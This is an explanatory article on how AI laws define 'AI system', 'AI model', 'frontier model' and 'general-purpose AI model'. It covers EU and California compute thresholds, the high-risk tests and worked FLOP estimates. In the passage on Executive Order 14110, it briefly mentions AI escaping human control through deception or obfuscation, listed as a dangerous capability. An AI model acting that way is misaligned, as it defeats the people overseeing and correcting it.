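# How legal definitions of AI systems and models decide what regulation covers

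## What a definition does in an AI law

Artificial intelligence law consists of the statutes, regulations and executive orders that govern how people build, sell and use AI. Most of it is recent. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024 and California's law on the most powerful AI models from September 2025. New York and China also have rules. These laws impose duties, such as testing a product for dangerous behaviour or publishing a safety plan. A duty applies to a company only if the company and its product meet the law's definitions, which are usually set out in a clause near the front. A developer whose model falls just outside the definition has no duties under that law, however dangerous the model may be.

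Drafting the clause is hard because "AI" has no settled meaning. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised), Schuett noted that the word covers programs that play games, write text, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease, which carry very different risks. The meaning also changes over time. Schuett quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy: "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". He advised leaving the word out of scope clauses and naming the risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead. Legislators have mostly kept the word and defined narrower categories within it.

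### The parts of a scope clause

A scope clause ("this law applies to AI systems") depends on a definition ("AI system means...") to establish what counts as an AI system, so a reader needs both. Schuett splits scope into four questions: what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. Exemptions then narrow that scope.

AI laws usually cover systems or models. An AI model is a trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. An AI system is a working product or tool that combines one or more models with an interface and other software. For example, ChatGPT was a system that let people type questions to GPT-3.5, a model. A law can also cover the service that a company offers to the public.

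Whether a law targets the AI model or the system built on it changes who is held responsible for a harm. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) describes a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the application rather than the underlying model because the developers' additions had drawn out the material. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change.

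Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in official and academic documents, and 43 of "AI model". Statutes do not always distinguish systems from models. California's SB 53, as reproduced in the policy database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the EU's wording for an AI *system*.

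The EU AI Act's *Article 2* shows how a law can also set who it binds and where it applies. The Act's main actors are the provider, who develops a system or model (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses a system in the course of its work. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. SB 53, by contrast, binds only developers. The EU Act covers a provider outside the Union if it sells into the Union or if someone in the Union uses its system's output, so a firm in Toronto that ranks job candidates for an office in Lyon is covered.

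The EU AI Act exempts uses that are exclusively for military or national security purposes, products made solely for scientific research, and personal use by private individuals. Its exemption for research and testing before release covers "AI systems or AI models", but the one for free and open-source releases covers only systems and has exceptions.

"From when" can mean the date on which rules start to apply or the point in a product's life at which they do. The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply in August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. In a product's life, the EU Act mostly applies once the product reaches the market. SB 53 applies earlier because it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training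 of" a large enough model, so a company can enter the category before it has anything to sell.

### Ways to draw the category

A law also has to specify which instances of the regulated object it covers. Schuett discusses technique, use and capability as criteria. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, adds training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the setting in which people use the model. Money and public reach are also common tests. As an example of reach, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite the EU's law on online platforms, which singles out those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. A company can know the result of some of these tests much earlier than others.

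| Category drawn by | Example | When a company can know |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act: software built with any technique on an annexed list | At the design stage |
| Use | Biometric systems on the EU's high-risk list | When the provider settles the intended purpose |
| Capability | The 2023 US executive order: high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security | After training and testing |
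| Training compute | SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | Before training, as an estimate |
| Cost or revenue | California's vetoed bill SB 1047: over $100 million in training cost; SB 53: over $500 million in yearly revenue | Cost before training, as an estimate; revenue at the end of the year |
| Public reach | EU platform law: 45 million monthly users | After release |

Most recent laws combine several criteria. SB 53 uses compute to determine which models it covers and revenue to determine which companies have the heaviest duties.

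### Two kinds of error, two kinds of wording

Any of these lines will misclassify some cases. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that do not pose the risk the law targets. Schuett observes that many general definitions of AI would require regulating a program that plays board games. In the European Union, an AI system can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product such as a machine. By 2026, legislators had concluded that the original definition of that phrase was unclear enough to cover too much. The EU rewrote it to explain that features meant only to assist the user or improve performance serve no safety function.

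A definition can also be under-inclusive. Schuett gives the example of a definition that requires AI to achieve its goals. It would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, even though regulators should worry about such a car. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers asked for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A law on broadly capable models would not cover this system. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that gap deliberately because they thought more targeted rules would suit such tools better.

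Raising a numerical threshold exempts more harmless models from regulation, but it also exempts more dangerous ones. Nobody knows precisely at what level models become dangerous.

A definition's wording matters as much as its placement. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix the answer in advance, from standards, which leave it to someone's judgement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both to define "dual-use foundation model". As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* sets out, one definition depended on "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". The other, used for reporting, generally set a single threshold of more than 10^26 operations. An engineer can check whether a model meets that threshold, but the first definition requires an evaluator's judgement, and two evaluators could disagree.

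A standard adapts to new circumstances, but it can leave a company unsure whether the law applies. Courts object when that uncertainty goes too far. In 1926 the US Supreme Court condemned statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess at" their meaning. A rule is more certain but can become outdated. In the 1990s US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly.

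### Training compute and how to estimate it

AI legislators have most often used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal category applies or is presumed to apply. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. Laws count the total operations over all of training, not the speed of the machines. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. The total and the speed are easy to confuse. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful 2026 comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second".

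For a language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model processes one token in training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Some models switch on only part of their parameters for each token, and then only the active ones count.)

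Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the Act presumes "systemic risk", and well below the American threshold of 10^26. The same model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold. The total can also be checked against the hardware. At their full rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would take about 19 weeks to do this much computation. Real training runs take longer because they reach only a fraction of that speed.

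A tenfold difference in the compute threshold greatly changes who is covered. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

The formula covers the main training run, which engineers call pre-training, but laws may count more. SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning (further training that changes or specialises a model) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler favoured leaving these out because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) attributes current frontier advances to reinforcement learning after the main run, so leaving out later training would probably matter more today.

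### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to regulate capability. For example, the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities". Compute is a stand-in for capability. Its main advantage, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), is that regulators can use it to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. Capability can't be tested until there is a model to test, which is too late for a rule about, say, protecting the model from theft during training.

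Heim and Koessler add that the company renting out the chips can confirm the total compute without seeing the developer's data or design, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will get a weaker model if its methods stay the same. They also point out that compute tracks cost, so the threshold keeps small firms and universities out of the category. They put the computing bill for 10^26 operations at about $70 million, based on what they called an optimistic rental price, while Anderljung and colleagues had put it at nearly $100 million or more. The gap shows that a threshold in dollars depends on assumptions that a threshold in operations avoids.

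California wrote much of this reasoning into SB 53. The law instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is only loosely linked to danger. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. They therefore wanted the threshold to be a first filter that selects models for scrutiny, with test results determining which precautions the developer must take.

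### How "foundation model" and "frontier AI" entered the law

A law that sets a compute threshold must also name what the threshold applies to, and the two most common terms came from research papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford report, coined "foundation model" for any model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The report considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it failed to convey that such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it. (The EU later chose "general-purpose" anyway.) "Foundation model" is a broad term, and one of the report's first examples was BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters. Legislators worried about catastrophe don't want to regulate BERT, so a law that borrows the term needs a second test to narrow it.

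In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined "frontier AI" as "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. They warned that this definition was too imprecise for regulation. In an appendix, they considered possible replacements, found none fully satisfying, and offered as one simple option a threshold of, for example, 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

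Three months later Executive Order 14110 used the same number. Its other definition listed dangerous capabilities that match three of the paper's four examples: weapons design by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and escape from human control by means of "deception or obfuscation" (the paper has "deception and obfuscation"). It left out the fourth, disinformation. The overlap makes it likely, but does not prove, that the drafters worked from the paper. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) found that drafters often reuse whole definitions, even in laws with quite different aims. According to CSIS, the order's threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

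The definition of "frontier model" in California's SB 53 no longer refers to danger. It covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. The law defines catastrophic risk separately and uses that term in the duties it imposes. The older sense survives outside statutes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no compute threshold. A model that matched the best in the world after 10^25 operations of training would be frontier AI under that definition but not a frontier model under SB 53.

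## European Union: "AI system" and "high-risk AI system"

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, apply only to products that meet two tests. The product must be an "AI system", which depends mainly on how engineers built it, and it must be "high-risk", which depends mainly on what people will use it for. Software that fails the first test is exempt from these duties, even if it decides who gets a mortgage. The Act's rules for AI systems don't use training compute, although its separate chapter on general-purpose models does.

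### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft defined an AI system as software built with at least one technique from an annex and able to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex had three entries. The first was machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's steps. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third was "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

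Developers can check their method against a list, and the draft let the Commission update the annex without a new law. But the third entry covered much software that is not usually called AI. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to sales figures uses a statistical approach, and a delivery firm's route planner uses search. In December 2022 the national governments dropped that entry from their version, arguing that the definition had to separate AI from simpler software. The European Parliament abandoned the list in June 2023 and backed wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

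The OECD had adopted its definition in 2019 as part of a non-binding recommendation. According to Adams and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted a push to update such definitions so that they clearly covered generative models. In November 2023, the OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, made "infers" the main verb, and replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", since a trained model can pursue goals that nobody wrote down. The EU's negotiators adopted nearly all of this revision in Article 3(1) of the final Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the wording has not changed since.

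### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The definition took effect on 2 February 2025. Four days later, the European Commission approved draft guidelines on how to interpret it, and formally adopted them that July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split Article 3(1) into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

| Wording | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
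|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Anything that runs on hardware and software, including quantum computers and even biological systems that compute | Almost nothing |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people; a system qualifies even if someone types in every input | Tools that people control entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning during use is optional, because of the word "may" | Nothing |
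| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encoded, or that an observer could deduce from the system's behaviour | Almost nothing |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Developers used machine learning or a logic- and knowledge-based technique | Most ordinary software |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output, which ordinary software can also produce | Very little |
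| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects such as a robot arm, or on digital spaces and data flows | Very little |

Under the Act, an AI system infers *how* to generate outputs. The Commission takes this to refer to the building phase, whereas in everyday technical usage a spam filter "infers" when it classifies an email. To build such a filter, people label thousands of emails as spam or not spam, and training finds the patterns that separate the two groups. The finished filter then applies those patterns to new mail. It is an AI system because nobody wrote the sorting rule. A filter that blocks every message containing a word from a list typed in by an employee is not an AI system, although the two may look the same to someone whose email is blocked.

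The Commission's reading relies on *Recital 12*, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose and guide courts in interpreting it. The recital names two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. These are the first two entries of the 2021 annex, the list that legislators removed from the definition. The recital omits the annex's statistical entry.

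The second family is harder to separate from ordinary software. The same recital excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons", yet people also write the rules of an expert system. The distinction seems to be that an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions about new cases, while a payroll program just executes its instructions. The Commission's guidelines don't apply this distinction consistently. They count early medical expert systems, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms, as AI, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ.

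### The software that the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude four groups of software. The Commission's general reason is that some systems can infer only "in a narrow manner" and have little capacity to analyse patterns or adjust their own output.

Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. Examples include a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month and a dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending what to promote. Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for problems too large to solve exactly. The Commission's example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position with a formula, without having learned from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was broadly this type of program.

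The simple prediction group covers programs that predict that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average, or that a shop's sales for the day will match its usual daily sales. The optimisation group covers systems that speed up an established calculation. For example, a weather service might train a model to approximate how clouds behave and feed the results into its existing physics simulation, or a satellite operator might predict network traffic to allocate bandwidth.

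The Commission excludes these systems for different reasons. A database query involves no learning. The cloud model does learn from data, but the Commission excludes it because it only makes another calculation faster. The Commission concedes that simple predictors may technically count as machine learning too, but excludes them because their performance is so basic. Article 3(1) mentions neither of these last two reasons. The Commission adds that long-established use can be a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing, which comes close to making a legal test out of John McCarthy's complaint that people stop calling something AI once it works.

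### Is a credit score AI?

These exclusions matter most for linear and logistic regression, two old statistical methods. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades to estimate whether a borrower will default. A lender starts with, say, 100,000 past loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted". A fitting procedure then finds the weight for each piece of information that best matches those outcomes. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

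z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (debt ÷ yearly income)

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who owes 40% of a year's income and has missed two payments gets z = −0.8, a 31% chance of default. The same applicant with no missed payments gets z = −2.4, or about 8%. If the lender refuses anyone above 15%, it refuses this applicant only because of the two missed payments.

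A lender arguing that this scorecard falls outside the Act can cite the guidelines' passage on optimisation. It excludes systems that accelerate or approximate established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", and says that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Scorecards have also been used for a long time, which the Commission treats as a sign that a system falls outside the Act.

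But the same guidelines describe supervised learning, a core AI technique, as learning from labelled examples and generalising to new cases, which fits the scorecard almost perfectly. One of the Commission's examples of AI is fraud detection trained on labelled transactions, which an engineer could build with logistic regression. The optimisation passage, read as a whole, concerns tools that make other calculations faster. The Commission explains that these tools' adjustments improve computing performance without changing how the tools make decisions. A scorecard exists to inform a decision, so it doesn't fit that group well. It doesn't fit the simple-prediction group well either, because those examples mostly predict an average, while a scorecard gives different applicants different answers.

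Critics of an exclusion for regression can also rely on the Act itself. Article 3(1) does not require a system to be complicated. The recital excludes rules that people alone defined, and no person chose the weight of 0.8. Most importantly, the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If logistic regression is not AI, that entry does not cover one of the standard ways of assessing creditworthiness. Two lenders could then have the same data and turn down the same people, but only the one using the newer method would have duties under the Act.

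The Commission's position is also defensible. Legislators asked it to separate AI from traditional software, and they deliberately removed "statistical approaches" from the text. A bank's analyst can read a scorecard's weights on a single page, so some of the dangers that led to the Act are smaller. When the European Union amended the Act in 2026, it listed the risks specific to AI as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Most of these risks are low for a short formula, but it can still be biased if the past loans were.

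Even a definition of "AI system" wide enough to include spreadsheets would regulate few of them, because almost none would meet the high-risk test. The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Too narrow a definition is a bigger problem because it removes products from every part of the law, including the bans.

A scorecard fitted to data is therefore probably an AI system, but a lender who disagrees can cite the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on the score. That law does not define AI, so the applicant's rights under it do not depend on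 the technique behind the score.

### High-risk by use

An AI system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first is through product safety law, if the system is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product requires an outside assessment before sale. The second is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

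The provider's intended purpose decides whether a system falls within Annex III, so a provider could seemingly avoid the high-risk category by describing that purpose carefully. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) are meant to prevent this. The Commission would consider instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents together. If a company presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended. Terms of service that forbid recruitment would not help a company whose sales material shows a recruiter using the product.

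Responsibility can also pass from a provider to its customer. A customer who turns a general office assistant into a tool for choosing employees can become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties.

A system can be on the Annex III list and still escape. Under Article 6(3) it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The provider must also show that the system is meant for at least one of these limited roles:

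- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- preparing for an assessment that falls under Annex III

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for the exemption. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, finances, health or behaviour. Most tools that score individuals probably profile them, so the exemption mainly applies to software that handles documents.

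### A hiring tool under both tests

Suppose a product ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The vendor trained it on 50,000 old applications, each labelled by whether the company hired the person. It scores each new CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter reads the twenty with the highest scores.

The ranking tool is an AI system because it learned from labelled data how to score applicants, and each score is a recommendation that affects what happens to an applicant. It is also on the high-risk list, because Annex III covers systems for recruitment and selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

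The vendor cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the tool only does preparatory work and a human makes every hiring decision, because the score evaluates how well a named person is likely to do the job, which is profiling. Human involvement would be a weak defence even without profiling. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a hiring tool can be high-risk when it materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Nobody opened applicant 21's CV, which suggests that the score had such an influence here.

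Small changes to the product can alter the result. A version that only spots duplicate applications is still an AI system if the vendor built it with machine learning, but it can use the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task and evaluates nobody. The vendor must document its assessment that the exemption applies before selling the product, and must register the system in an EU database.

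Suppose a recruiter replaces the ranking tool with a filter that rejects anyone without a forklift licence or with a gap of more than six months in their work history. A person wrote both rules, and the software only applies them. That is basic data processing, so the filter fails the first test, and the high-risk rules, including the duties to test and document the tool, do not apply. The rule about gaps may shut out many parents and people who have been ill, perhaps more of them than the trained model would. Discrimination law can still apply to the employer.

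Real products are often harder to classify. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, used the draft Act to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share of that sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators finished Article 6(3) after the study, and the Commission published its worked examples later, so the unclear share may be different now. The Commission's examples are still a draft, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

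### The high-risk rules after the Digital Omnibus

As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems are law but do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest, partly because of a lack of technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

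The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1), the exemption in Article 6(3) or the Annex III list. It kept the duty to register exempted systems but shortened the form. Most of its changes to the categories concern products. It narrowed the definition of "safety component", but a convenience feature still counts as one if its failure would endanger health or safety. AI in a product is no longer high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for radio interference. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent ones into machinery law by August 2028.

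The Omnibus is also relevant to the older argument over statistics. Its codes for the organisations that will assess high-risk systems include AI based on "search and optimisation" and machine learning on "structured data", the kind of data that a credit scorecard uses. The codes only classify systems that already count as AI, so they prove little about any particular scorecard. Still, they make it harder to argue that simple data or an old technique is enough to put a system outside the Act.

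The postponement also gives vendors more time to bring systems to market before the high-risk duties begin. Those duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date, and the European Union has clarified that selling or putting into use a single unit before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. If the vendor of the warehouse tool makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a rival that launches the following January must meet them from the start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of their age. For other systems, how long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, since most software companies update their products regularly.

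## European Union: "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk"

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on a system having a particular purpose, as the warehouse hiring tool does. A large language model doesn't have one. It can rank job applicants, translate a contract or write malicious code, and its developer often cannot predict which of these a customer will want. The Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which classifies them by capability and, in practice, by training compute.

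Every provider in this category must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack.

### How the category got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk applications. A model with no fixed use fit none of these categories until someone built a product on it, and the duties would then have fallen on the product's maker rather than the model's developer. A start-up that built a hiring tool on another firm's language model, for example, would have had to answer for training data it had never seen. European Parliament Research credits the Council, which represents the national governments,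 and the European Parliament with adding a chapter on general-purpose models.

The Council's first proposal, in 2022, still relied on intended use. It covered any AI *system* whose provider intended it to perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. An ordinary dictation program might have met that definition. Researchers had not agreed on an alternative. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), The Future Society, a non-profit, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions in 2023 and found that they did not converge and that some conflated general-purpose systems with foundation models or generative AI.

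By December 2023 the negotiators had moved the category from systems to models. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) contains nearly the final definition, along with the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Two later edits changed the chapter's scope. One added an exception for models in research and prototyping. The other changed the basis for systemic risk from a model's reach "and" its harmful effects to its reach "or" its harmful effects, so a model with few users can qualify.

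The Act now regulates both AI systems and general-purpose models. *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* points out that one of the Act's recitals calls for the notion of a general-purpose model to be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". A chatbot is still a system, with duties that depend on its use, but separate duties apply to the model inside it, so a company that makes both must meet both sets of duties.

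### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products.

Some of the wording excludes very little. The article mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision only as an example, introduced by the word "including", so a model trained another way can still qualify. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word, without human labels. How a company releases the model doesn't matter either, and almost any capable model can go into a variety of products.

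The definition therefore depends mostly on generality and competence, and the Act defines neither. A translation model that handles 200 languages might perform 200 tasks or one. A chatbot that summarises, translates and answers questions performs three tasks, unless they all count as "producing text". Competence is also hard to judge. A model that solves 60% of school maths problems would have looked competent in 2020 and looks poor now, and the Act doesn't specify whether to compare it with people, with other models or with what its users need. Oddly, a model that does many things badly falls outside the definition even if people rely on it, which is similar to the problem with the self-driving car that cannot recognise pedestrians.

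The article ends with an exception for models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The exception is important for models that companies keep for internal use.

### The 10^23 test and the kinds of output

The European Commission published its interpretation, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, in July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect. The guidelines acknowledge that Article 3(63) contains no criteria that a company could check, and that nobody could write a complete list of tasks. Under their two-part "indicative criterion", a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (as text or speech) or images or video from text.

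The 10^23 FLOP threshold is based on recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large training set "should be considered to display significant generality". The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size and found that 10^23 FLOP of training compute was typical. The criterion for outputs is based on the judgement that a model that generates language can also use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which no other kind of output allows to the same extent.

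Switching from parameters to compute changes some answers. One of the eight models has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This model easily meets the recital's size test but falls below the Commission's compute threshold. Another model has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital's test, but it exceeds the Commission's threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

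The consultation draft set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the Commission also considered benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, but called them "too immature" to classify models reliably. It raised the threshold after deciding that some of its original reference models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

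The criterion can be wrong in both directions, and the Commission allows for exceptions. Most of its own examples are models above the compute line that stay outside the category:

| Model | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Text model that handles few tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
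| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Sharpens low-resolution images | 10^24 | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Writes songs from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Models the weather | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

The image sharpener is an odd example because it turns images into images, while the criterion covers only images made from text, but this doesn't change the result. The range of tasks decides all the narrow cases, and that is the vague part of Article 3(63) that the numerical threshold was supposed to replace. The threshold is most useful for ordinary language models, where there is seldom much doubt.

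### Which computation counts

The European Commission has providers count computation differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly adjusted the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must use a "cumulative" total of all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model wrote). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. If the developer builds on an existing model's parameters, the computation used to train that model counts too.

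The total excludes safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments whose only use was what the engineers learned from them, synthetic data that anyone can download, and separate models that score answers during training. The most important exclusion is the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs.

Take the model with 400 billion parameters from the earlier example, which needed 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has it write 2 trillion tokens of private training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

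2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer then trains a smaller model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including this text:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The smaller model's cumulative total is 3.4 × 10^24, about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If the parent's training counted, the total would be almost four times the threshold. One reason to leave it out is that a parent can have dozens of descendants, most of them much weaker. But a regulator would want to know about the descendants that are nearly as capable as their parent, and the formula treats all descendants alike.

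Providers may estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations in good faith might therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

### The one-third rule for modified models

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, and the Commission did not want each of them to become the provider of a new model. Under its test, a company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

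Suppose a legal publisher fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of case law:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A third of the original model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 1.2 × 10^25, which is 500 times what the publisher used. The publisher would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Hardly any fine-tuning would have met this test when the European Commission wrote it. The Commission acknowledges this and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

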